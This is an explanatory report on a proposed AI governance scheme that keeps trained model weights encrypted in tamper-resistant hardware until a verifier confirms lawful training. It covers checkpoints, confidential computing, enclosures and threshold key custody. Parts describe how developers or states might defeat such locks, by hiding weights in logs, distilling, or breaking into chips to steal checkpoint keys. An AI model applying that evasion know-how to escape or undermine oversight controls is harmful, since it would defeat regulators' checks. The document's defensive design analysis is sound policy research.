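# Withholding the Decryption Key to a Trained AI Model Until Its Training and Compliance Are Verified

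## The arrangement and the problem it addresses

Withholding the decryption key to a trained AI model is a proposed way to make AI developers follow agreed rules. The developer, a company or state, trains the model on hardware that releases the finished model only in encrypted form. A verifier, which could be a national regulator, a treaty partner or a joint body, holds the key or a share of it. The verifier hands the key over once agreed checks have passed. Until then, the developer cannot use the model it paid to train. Nobody has built such a system, though researchers have published most of the parts separately, often for other purposes.

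### Why finding out later may not help

A trained model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them in readable form can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put one copy at about 810 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a one-terabyte drive, and cite estimates that training a model of that class costs 60 to 120 million dollars.

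Now suppose a rule caps the computation that may go into a model, a developer breaks it, and inspectors find out a month afterwards. They can fine the company and order it to delete the model, but they have no way of knowing how many copies exist. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early and influential plan for checking how companies and states train their models, concedes the point. The weights of an illegally trained model can from then on be "copied undetectably", and they can run on consumer graphics cards. Shavit left that problem out of scope. The plan's worked example gives inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a large training run within 30 days of its end, which is respectable for an inspectorate and also plenty of time to copy a file. (Inspectors could aim to catch runs earlier, at a fraction of their final size, but they would have to examine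 more chips.)

The FlexHEG *Memo* (2024), a short proposal for tamper-proof AI hardware, raises a second worry, that penalties may be moot if the violation has already led to a catastrophe.

Key withholding moves the check to a point before anyone has a readable copy, so a model that fails stays encrypted. This only works if no one has obtained a readable copy earlier, and training produces many copies. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so that they don't have to start over after a hardware fault. A checkpoint from the last few days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model, so the encryption has to cover checkpoints too.

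### Keys, fingerprints and protected processors

Encryption turns a readable file into one that looks like random data, and a key turns it back. A key of only 256 bits can lock all 810 gigabytes of a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The verifier can therefore control the model without storing the weights or ever seeing them. Several parties can also hold shares of one key, so that none of them can use it alone.

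A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that fixes a file's content without revealing it. If a developer published the hash of its training data in January and swapped a single document before an inspection in June, the hash of the altered data would not match the published one.

The checks must run where neither side can cheat or steal. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep the code and data inside it out of reach of the machine's operator. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), for example, a developer sends an encrypted model into such an environment, which decrypts the model, runs a safety test on it and releases a single aggregated result.

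To let an outsider verify that this happened, the chip supplies an attestation, a signed statement about which hardware and software it is running. In the same scheme, the attestation ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score, so that a developer cannot pass with one model and claim the result for another. This depends on the hardware resisting attack. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see reasons to expect that attackers could break the versions now on sale.

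### The six steps

Put together, the arrangement runs as follows.

1. **Agree the rules.** The parties settle what counts as a compliant model and which checks will decide it. Shavit lists properties that a verifier could determine from the training process: the total computation, whether the data contained (say) code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used reinforcement learning, and how the model scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Rules can combine these, for instance by setting a lower ceiling on test scores for models with a lot of training in writing code.
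2. **Commit to the training plan.** Before training starts, the developer publishes a hash of what it intends to do.
3. **Train on locked hardware.** In the FlexHEG design (the name stands for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a second, auditable processor sits beside each AI chip and controls what leaves it. The developer meanwhile keeps a training transcript, the record of code, data, settings and checkpoints that shows how the model came about.
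4. **Export encrypted weights.** The finished weights leave the hardware only as an encrypted file. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, a longer study of the FlexHEG idea, include this among the policies that the hardware would allow.
5. **Run the checks.** The verifier compares the transcript with the commitment and tests the locked model. It also has to make sure that it is testing the right file, a requirement that appears in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit): the weights under test must verifiably match those that the developer trained or will deploy.
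6. **Release the key or open a dispute.** If the checks pass, the verifier releases its key or share. If one fails, the model stays locked while the parties work out whether the developer broke a rule or the check raised a false alarm, that is, failed a model that in fact complied.

The commitment in step 2 can be very compact. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a single published value,

$$h = H\big(H(\text{architecture}) \,\|\, R(\text{starting weights}) \,\|\, R(\text{dataset}) \,\|\, H(\text{claims})\big)$$

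where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. $R$ is a Merkle root, a hash built up as a tree of smaller hashes, which lets the developer prove later that one document belonged to the dataset without showing the others. The claims are limits that the developer promises to respect, such as a maximum number of operations. The limits are public and the architecture stays secret. On its own, though, $h$ is only a declaration of intent, since a developer could publish one plan and carry out another. Hence the checks in step 5.

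Steps 2 to 5 all have published designs, though some are much more mature than others. The last step is largely an inference from related proposals. Some published proposals would require several parties to approve a large training run with cryptographic signatures, but that approval comes at the start of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists even for this, and lists among the open questions who manages the keys and what happens when a signatory fails to respond. No published design appears to cover the whole process, in which the key is withheld until checks on the training have passed and there is a procedure for when they fail.

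The closest match comes from research on privacy. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted execution environment recomputes a random selection of training steps and stops the run if a result is off by more than a set tolerance. It releases the final model, with a certificate, only after every queued check has finished. This nearly matches steps 5 and 6. But the graphics chip that does the heavy computation keeps its own copy of the parameters under training, so a developer who controls that chip would already have most of what it wants and would be waiting only for the certificate. The scheme is also small in scale and has no outside authority that could refuse release.

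### Verification and enforcement

Verification means finding out whether someone kept the rules, and enforcement means stopping or penalising them if they did not. In arms control, different bodies usually do these two jobs. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks what states do with nuclear material and, when something looks wrong, mainly reports it to the United Nations Security Council, leaving the response to governments.

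Key withholding combines verification and enforcement. A model that fails a check stays unusable without anyone having to pass a resolution or win a court case. Under ordinary law, a slow regulator helps violators, because a violation continues until the regulator acts. With key withholding, delay instead hurts honest developers, who can't use a compliant model until the verifier clears it.

Petrie and colleagues see this kind of prevention as an advantage of building rules into hardware because it reduces the need for intrusive monitoring and costly punishment. Baker and colleagues are more wary of chips that refuse to run forbidden work, which also combine checking with blocking. They warn that whoever controls such a mechanism could use it against the chips' owner. One safeguard they mention is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Another is to let the verifier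 see what the chips are licensed to do but not veto it. If the second safeguard were applied to decryption keys, the verifier could see every decryption but block none of them. This would be verification alone, so the copying problem would return.

Withholding the key lets the verifier judge what the developer did, whereas approval at the start of training relies on what it planned to do. The drawback is that the developer pays for training before it learns whether it passed verification.

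### A regulator and its companies, or two rival states

Shavit distinguishes two relationships in which someone might want to verify training, and the lock would do rather different work in each.

In the domestic case, a government oversees companies on its own territory. It can already demand records and impose civil and criminal penalties, and a company that thinks the regulator has treated it unfairly can usually go to court. But the government often lacks independent knowledge of the training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than roughly $10^{25}$ operations, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that this threshold relies on developers' own reports. Withholding the key would give the regulator time to review the training, because the company could not deploy the model, leak it or lose it to thieves during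 the review. It would give the regulator little power that it could not get from legislation.

Rival states have no court with power over them both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, and it makes verification central because the members would not trust each other. If a member cheated, withholding the decryption key to its model would be milder than the responses Baker and colleagues list, which include sanctions, export controls, cheating in return and, at the extreme, cyber or military attack.

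It is also much harder to arrange. A regulator might trust the chipmaker, but a rival state will ask who designed the chip, who made it and who has had access to it since. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that under some agreements each state has to prove its own compliance while it checks the others'. With key withholding, each would then be waiting for keys that the other helped to control. States may also refuse to let secret data off site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, requires that confidential data stay in the monitored facility, even when encrypted. Key withholding could meet this requirement if the encrypted weights stayed in the data centre and the verifier held only the key.

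Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they tried today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, the lock would work only on chips that have it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such hardware provides no information about data centres that lack it, and Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features. A state that had gathered enough of those chips could train a model outside the arrangement and use it without waiting for a key.

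### Where the idea comes from

The idea of joint control over a model predates the current debate. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) examined whether two or more parties could train a model so that each had to consent to every use of it, and proposed giving each party a different part of the weights. The missing part then works rather like a withheld key, except that a party holding the rest can try to retrain what it lacks, a shortcut that a good encryption key does not allow. The study focused on how much training that would take.

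Three pieces of work from 2023 approached the problem differently. Shavit's plan supplied the method of checking training against a transcript but did not lock the trained model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, about a public trust that would supply training data, came closer to controlling deployment. Once the training passed the check, the trust would send the hash of the approved weights to the cloud company, which would compare it with the model the developer wanted to deploy. This fails when the developer uses its own machines, and encryption is one way to solve that problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, worked with the French company Mithril Security on a demonstration of secure hardware as a tool for governing AI.

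The FlexHEG memo followed in August 2024. The last of its seven policy options is a requirement to encrypt weights so that only certain FlexHEG devices can use them, "optionally according to specific rules". In the same month, Petrie and colleagues described one possible rule, under which a chip could decrypt and run the model only if it applied certain safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a verifier who knows which chips can decrypt a model also knows where all use of it takes place. These conditions concern what happens to the model after training. Key withholding adds the condition that the developer trained it as agreed.

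## How hardware keeps the weights encrypted, and how far it can be trusted

Under key withholding, the developer must never hold a readable copy of the weights, even though its own chips compute them. This is harder than encrypting a file, because the developer usually owns the data centre, employs the technicians and writes the training code. Chips can't train a large model on encrypted numbers at any practical speed, so the weights exist in readable form inside the hardware for weeks or months, and the hardware must stop them from leaving unencrypted.

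### From the chip to the encrypted file

FlexHEG is probably the most developed design for this kind of hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with the second, auditable processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor can encrypt whatever leaves the chip so that only a chosen recipient can read it, and its design would be open source.

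In *Part II*, the technical volume of the same study, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour placing a component they call an interlock on the only route by which data and instructions can enter or leave the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then watch and control this traffic without relying on the chip's own reports. Engineers could also fit the same interlock to chips from different makers without knowing much about how each one works inside.

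A large model needs thousands of such chips, and they exchange intermediate results constantly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100s. If the hardware encrypted only the finished file, anyone who tapped the cables during training could collect the weights. The guarantee processors therefore set up encrypted links before training starts:

1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which, using a unique ID for each device.
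2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send to. (Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.) It finds them in a local table or asks an outside authority, which can refuse.
3. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key, a temporary key for the data it will send.
4. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
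5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the incoming data.

The slow public-key method protects only the session keys, and a much faster method protects the data. Technicians in the data centre see only encrypted traffic. If an outside authority approves the links in step 2, it also learns how many chips are working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments could use encrypted links in this way to check or limit the size of a cluster.

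To save work, the protocol has each device use one session key for all its recipients, a weakness that matters for key withholding. An attacker who breaks into one device gets the session keys of every device that sends data to it, and can also read what those devices send to others. Some clusters use network switches that do arithmetic on passing data. Those switches have to decrypt the data first, so they would need the same protection as the chips.

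The published FlexHEG design encrypts exported weights for other FlexHEG devices. Encrypting them for a verifier instead is an inference from that design, though a small one. At the end of training, the guarantee processors would encrypt the weights with a new random key, encrypt that key with the verifier's public key (or split it among several holders), and erase their own copy. The developer would be left with the encrypted weights and the encrypted key, but could not decrypt either.

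### Checkpoints and disguised weights

Meta's training run stopped 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. When faults are this frequent, a developer has to save checkpoints often. Saving one every hour would produce about 1,300 in that time, and the developer could take a readable copy of any late checkpoint and finish training it on other chips.

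Checkpoints also need a different key from the finished weights. The cluster must read them to resume training after a fault, and if it needed the verifier's key each time, every broken chip would stop training until an official responded. The guarantee processors must therefore hold the checkpoint keys themselves, pass them to replacement devices, and keep them until training ends. This means the developer's building contains the keys to a nearly finished model for months.

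The lock also has to cover every way out of the machine. Petrie and Aarne describe three networks in NVIDIA's 72-chip Blackwell racks. One links the racks to each other, a second connects them to storage and the internet, and technicians use a third to monitor the hardware. Checkpoints travel over the second, so an interlock that guarded only the links between racks would miss them. The monitoring network is a risk too. In the company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) warn that the management controller in an ordinary server can give a technician full access to the machine. When NVIDIA's chips run in their protected mode, the controller can read little more than whether the card is working.

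Even if every channel out of the hardware is guarded, a developer who writes the training code could hide pieces of the weights in output that engineers need to read, such as error rates, debugging logs and sample answers. Petrie and Aarne discuss the reverse, where a developer brings in the results of an earlier training run disguised as ordinary data, to conceal how much computation went into a model. One of their remedies is to admit small amounts of unexplained data but keep a running total.

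A similar limit could apply to unencrypted output. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second, a developer could smuggle out all 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B in just over nine days. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take two and a half years, or about eight months if the developer first shrank the weights to a quarter of their size by rounding them. The limit would therefore have to be very low, which would make it harder for engineers to find out why a training run was going wrong.

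Even a low limit on outgoing data might not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. Ten kilobytes per second is enough for roughly four billion words a month. The locked model could write that text inside the cluster, and the developer could train a second, unlocked model on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, cites work on a similar loophole in rules based on computation, where a developer trains a large "teacher" model, never deploys it, and uses it to produce a smaller model that falls below the threshold. The verifier would need to limit what a locked model may generate, as well as how much data leaves the building.

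### What the encryption costs

Encrypting the finished file takes very little time. The fastest network cards with built-in encryption handle 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, so a single card could encrypt it in about 20 seconds. Encrypting a checkpoint of the same size every hour would take about half a per cent of the running time, and less in practice because many cards would share the work.

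Protecting the traffic between chips throughout training costs more. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate for the H100, using a standard method called AES-GCM that hides data and also exposes any attempt to change it. They put the work at 75 operations per byte, of which 50 go on hiding the data and 25 on detecting changes. An H100 can carry out about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ simple integer operations per second, so the share of its capacity that encryption would take up is

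$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{bytes per second} \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}}$$

| Traffic to encrypt | Speed (gigabytes per second) | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring chips | 900 | about 3% |
| The chip's own high-speed memory | 3,000 | about 11% |
| PCIe, the route to the wider network | 128 | about 0.5% |

The PCIe formula in *Part II* mistakenly uses the memory speed of 3,000 gigabytes per second, which would give 11 per cent. But the stated result of 0.5 per cent is correct for the PCIe speed of 128 gigabytes per second given elsewhere in the document.

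Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead of the AI chip. The percentages would then be better read as shares of electricity and board space. The delay can also be small, because the hardware can do most of the AES-GCM calculation before the data arrives.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would ordinarily regard an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent as a significant burden. They estimate that this threshold would rise to 5 per cent if regulations required the hardware and 20 per cent if it had high-level backing. By these estimates, a regulator could probably require encryption of NVLink, but encrypting memory would need much stronger support. Memory may not need encrypting if it sits inside the tamper-proof enclosure with the chip, because the hardware then only has to encrypt data entering or leaving the enclosure.

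They also describe a cheaper scheme, in which the devices authenticate a random sample of the traffic. This can reveal tampering, but the data stays readable in transit, so the scheme would not work for key withholding.

### Chip, network card or enclosure

Engineers could build the lock into the AI chip or into a network card next to it, and could put an enclosure around either.

A lock inside the chip can monitor the chip's activity most closely, and its signals are the hardest to intercept. But only the chipmaker can add it, and outsiders will struggle to audit a proprietary design. Baker and colleagues also point to a conflict of interest. When the same chip does the training and the checking, better security can slow the chip or delay its release, and the manufacturer has commercial reasons to avoid both.

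Chipmakers have nonetheless built part of what is needed. Their technology, called confidential computing, extends a trusted execution environment from a server's main processor to its AI chips and encrypts the data that passes between them. Until recently it did not scale well. On NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, eight chips could work together in a protected mode, but NVIDIA left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted to improve performance. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink in hardware, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's general support for confidential mode on the B200 chip still covered only one chip at a time. NVIDIA now supports groups of up to eight and reports that models run at up to 98 per cent of their normal speed. A customer confirmed that the eight-chip version worked in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace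 NVLink encryption?*

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 AI chips, and NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection among those chips and the rack's 36 main processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave are among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. The racks' networking software can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. Ansari's April 2026 paper treats the lack of support for multiple chips as the central limitation of confidential computing on AI chips. That is out of date, although a training run with as many chips as Meta's would still need more than 220 of these racks.

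A bigger problem is that confidential computing hides data from the owner of the machines, but not from the customer using them. It lets a bank, for example, process its data on a cloud company's machines without the company seeing it. Key withholding has to keep the weights from the developer, who is in the bank's position and often in the cloud company's too. The developer could train a model confidentially and then save the weights in readable form.

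To prevent this, the verifier could require an approved training program with no command for saving readable weights, and use attestation to confirm that the chips were running it. But attestation only proves which software ran. Petrie and Aarne point out that a trusted execution environment makes records harder to fake but doesn't stop a developer from running different software. Preventing that would require hardware that can run only the approved program.

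A modified network card avoids some of these difficulties. A company other than the chipmaker can design it, and Amazon already fits its own cards to NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. The card handles the traffic between servers, can encrypt it at full speed and can read the chip's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising component for an outside group to modify, and outline a $10–100 million programme to develop a working version. However, NVLink traffic between chips in the same rack doesn't pass through the card, and a sophisticated attacker might be able to falsify what the card reads from memory. It would need to be combined with encrypted NVLink or an enclosure.

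An enclosure can be as small as a chip or as large as a rack, and Petrie and Aarne mention a whole data centre as the extreme case. Larger enclosures need less tailoring to a particular chip. They also need less encryption, because traffic that stays inside doesn't have to be encrypted, but a single breach exposes more chips. Cooling is difficult because air or liquid has to carry up to 1,200 watts of heat from each B200 chip through a wall designed to block intruders. Repairs may be the hardest problem, because for security nobody should open a sealed enclosure, yet Meta's cluster had hardware faults every day. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the unit keeps working after a few failures.

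### How hard it would be to break in

The record of commercial secure hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. The iPhone's protections, however, have improved. People used to bypass them routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for years.

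The same report finds that chip companies seldom invite leading outside experts to attack their products. These companies rarely offer rewards above 100,000 dollars, even for critical hardware flaws, which is little compared with the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

Specialised security devices do better, partly because they are simpler and built only for security. Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. None of the four has to cool a large AI chip. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

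That cost matters less for key withholding than for most other uses of secure hardware. A developer would have to tamper with thousands of chips to escape a licensing rule that switches off unapproved ones, but Petrie and Aarne note that it might need to break into only one to steal a model. A single H100 can't hold all of Llama 3.1 405B, but if it holds the checkpoint key, an attacker could use that key to decrypt the whole model. Designers could make this harder by having each device encrypt only its own portion of a checkpoint, with its own key. Since an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, an attacker would then have to break into at least eleven of them, which a determined state could presumably manage.

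A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that someone has opened it, isn't enough for key withholding, because by the time an inspector finds the broken seal, the developer has the weights. Seals, cameras and random inspections can provide tamper evidence fairly cheaply, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years of work. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware, as it is for nuclear inspectors, because even a state can't secretly alter thousands of chips one at a time. This argument works for limits on computation, where a few altered chips make little difference, but not for key withholding.

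Key withholding needs an enclosure that reacts during an attack. In one design, a fine mesh of conducting wire runs through the walls, and sensors detect any change in its electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. When they detect a break, the device erases its keys. It can also destroy the chip, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Erasing the keys would be enough to protect the model in training if it happened before the attacker could read them. Destroying the chip would also stop the developer from using the unlocked chip to train the next model.

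A device that erases its keys can also erase them by mistake. If a faulty sensor wiped the only copy of a checkpoint key, weeks of work would be lost. Someone would have to keep a backup, and the verifier is an obvious candidate, since it will hold the key to the finished model anyway.

How far the hardware can be trusted depends on who the developer is. A company that wanted to break the lock secretly would have to involve employees who might report it, and it would risk prosecution. Those risks have not always deterred companies. Petrie and Aarne recall that dozens of people at Volkswagen helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret attempt, and thousands if it had decided to leave the agreement openly. Current hardware might be good enough for a national regulator that can inspect data centres and protect whistleblowers. A lock used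 between rival states would need better protection than anything now on sale.

### Whether each side can trust the maker

The hardware is harder to trust if the developer helped to make it. A developer that is a state is unlikely to accept hardware designed entirely by its rival, so its own engineers may take part in the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that these engineers could introduce a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser. Reviewers might never find it. The AI chips may also come from the developer's own factories, which the verifier has no reason to trust.

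The developer has the opposite worry, because it would be installing equipment partly designed by a regulator or a rival on the main data route of its most valuable machines. A hidden function could shut the cluster down or leak its secrets. It could also introduce small errors that spoil a training run without anyone noticing, much as the Stuxnet worm sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

Researchers have proposed several safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source device, scan samples to check them against the published design, and take some apart. They would also keep the devices off the internet so that nobody could send a signal to all of them at once. Petrie and Aarne propose putting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each device and following the majority. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and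 the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that no one could trigger them remotely.

However, openness may conflict with physical security. Makers of tamper-resistant hardware often rely on keeping their methods secret, and IBM and Private Machines publish little about theirs. If two rivals can both inspect the hardware, each learns details that would help them attack it. Software can remain secure after its design is published because its security depends on keeping the key secret. Petrie and Aarne observe that physical security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, so publishing a hardware design is riskier.

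### How long it would take and what it would cost

Ansari's paper rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Physical inspection of data centres is in the top category. Attestation of the kind that chipmakers already sell is near-term. FlexHEG falls into the third category, as do attestation that could withstand a hostile state and the use of trusted execution environments to verify training. Ansari reports that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. (Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype, but it measures a chip's power use and is far from the complete device.)

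One author judged the ratings from published work, without a panel of experts, and secret government research may be further ahead. The rating for trusted execution environments is also based partly on the lack of multi-chip support, so it may now be a little harsh, but the rating for FlexHEG is harder to dispute.

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, followed by another 4 years before enough of the new chips are in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate a similar total of 3.7 to 7.9 years, with 1 to 4 years to change the leading chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier training. A modified network card or other add-on could be ready in 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate.

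Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres planned for the second half of the decade. That date now looks too early for anything built into the chip. Ansari adds a second deadline, since governments can require new features in AI chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them. Ansari expects that leverage to weaken between about 2032 and 2036. By the longer estimates, a project started today would finish in the same period.

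Replacing older, unlocked chips would be a separate expense. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Replacing that many with H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, though this is only an illustration and the number of chips in use has grown quickly since. Locking a single training cluster would cost far less. The 16,000 chips that Meta used would cost $480 million at the same price, but the older, unlocked chips would remain in use.

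Developers might also have to pay for new chips more than once. Manufacturers can fix some faults in a chip's built-in software after selling it, but they usually can't repair a hardware flaw. If someone found a serious hardware flaw in a lock built into the AI chip, the verifier would have to accept a lock that no longer worked or ask developers to replace their chips again. If the lock were in a separate card or enclosure, developers could replace that part and keep the chips.

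## Who holds the key and what releases it

When training ends, the developer has the encrypted model file and somebody else has the key. The key is just a random number, so a verifier that has it but no copy of the file can't run the model or learn anything about it.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format that keeps the encrypted model separate from its key. A model's owner can post the encrypted file on a public website and send the key only to approved users. This is safe because the owner controls the key. Under key withholding, the developer does not control the key, so it has to keep the encrypted file from the verifier almost as carefully as it would keep readable weights. A rival state that held the key could obtain the whole model if one spy in the data centre copied the encrypted file.

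In the same format, each block of weights has its own key, and a single master key encrypts all the block keys, so whoever holds the master key controls the model. The parties could transfer control by re-encrypting the small block keys, without re-encrypting the weights.

### Four forms of custody

| Who holds the key | Who could read the weights before release | Who can block release | If a holder loses a key or share |
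|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier alone | The verifier, if it gets the file | The verifier | Nobody can open the model without a backup |
| Developer and verifier, one share each | Neither without the other | Either | Nobody can open the model without a backup |
| Any two of three holders | Any two, if they get the file | Any two who refuse | The other two can still open it |
| Protected hardware that waits for signed approval | Nobody, unless someone breaks the hardware | Whoever has to sign | The parties can replace a signing key if the rules allow it, but a dead device takes the model key with it unless a second device has a copy |

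Letting the verifier alone hold the key is the easiest arrangement to set up, and a national regulator might well start with it. The developer has to trust the verifier not to steal the file and not to leak or lose the key. If the key were lost, the developer would have to train the model again. A backup of the key deals with that risk but gives thieves a second copy to steal.

Splitting the key between the developer and the verifier prevents the verifier from decrypting a stolen copy of the model. The hardware would draw a random 256-bit number as the developer's share and combine it with the key to make the verifier's share, so that each share looks random on its own. The developer could then veto the release of its own model, though it would seldom want to. However, if either share is lost, the model can't be decrypted.

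Even cryptography experts can lose a key. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes how the main academic association for cryptography ran its 2025 election with three trustees, each holding part of the decryption key. All three had to take part, so that no two of them could collude to read the votes. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, and the association had to annul the election, which is cheaper to repeat than a training run. The association will now require only two of the three keys, NDTV reports.

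### A two-of-three key

The standard way to make such a threshold key is a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that determining a straight line takes two points.

Suppose the secret is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Draw a random slope, say 3. The line is

$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}$$

and the secret is its value at $x = 0$. Each of the three holders gets the value at another point:

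$$f(1) = 10, \qquad f(2) = 13 \equiv 2, \qquad f(3) = 16 \equiv 5$$

If the holders of 10 and 2 agree to open the model, they work out the slope, $2 - 10 = -8 \equiv 3$. Then they step back from $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ and get the secret, $10 - 3 = 7$, without needing the third share. The holders of 10 and 5 could do the same. Their points are two steps apart, so the slope is $(5 - 10)/2 \equiv 6/2 = 3$, and the secret is again 7.

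One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10 at $x = 1$, but for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope takes the line through that point. If the secret were 4, for instance, the slope would be 6. Real systems replace 11 with a prime large enough for a 256-bit key and otherwise work the same way.

Whoever splits the key into shares knows the key, so neither the developer nor the verifier should do it. In a FlexHEG system, the guarantee processors could split it. The holders would need a way to test their shares before the hardware erased the key, because a wrong share looks the same as a correct one.

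With $n$ holders and a threshold of $t$, any $t$ of them can open the model, any $n - t + 1$ can block release by refusing, and the key survives the loss of $n - t$ shares. A two-of-three key survives one loss and gives no single holder a veto, while a three-of-three key gives every holder a veto but survives no losses. Any holder who can block release by refusing can therefore also make the model permanently inaccessible by losing its share. A verifier that insists on a veto could reduce this risk by splitting its own share among three of its offices, so that any two could rebuild it.

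Who holds the shares of the key matters as much as how many shares are needed to release it. If the developer, the verifier and a neutral body hold one share each and any two are enough, the developer and the neutral body can open the model over the verifier's objection. The parties might want this as a way to appeal the verifier's decision. If they don't, they could require the developer's share and divide the rest of the key among several members of a treaty body.

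Where the shares are combined also matters. If two officials send their shares to the developer, the developer has the complete key and the threshold no longer limits its use. If they send them to protected hardware instead, the key can be used there to decrypt the model without anyone seeing it.

### Attested key release

Companies already sell a way of sending a key only to a machine that can prove what it is. They use it to protect weights when a customer wants to run a model on servers that the model's owner doesn't control. In outline, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* works like this:

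1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and places the key in a key service, along with a policy that lists the approved software and hardware.
2. The customer starts a protected virtual machine on its own server, using software that the owner supplied and signed.
3. An attestation service sends the machine a new random number.
4. The machine replies with signed evidence about its main processor, its AI chip and its software, all tied to that number.
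5. The service compares the evidence with the policy. It rejects unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and evidence that is out of date.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

The random number in step 3 prevents the customer from reusing an earlier good reply. The customer could instead try to pass on a good reply from someone else's machine. To prevent this, the similar design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) includes a temporary public key in the signed evidence. The key service encrypts the model key with this public key, so only the machine that produced the evidence can read it.

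Pattern Labs and Anthropic also compare three places to put the key service. The owner's cloud account is the most convenient, but an attacker who took it over could get the key simply by changing a policy. A machine that the owner runs itself avoids this risk but is difficult to build securely. The service can also run inside the trusted execution environment, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this arrangement. However, some current environments have no permanent storage, so the service would have to stay on all the time there, and a power cut could erase the key.

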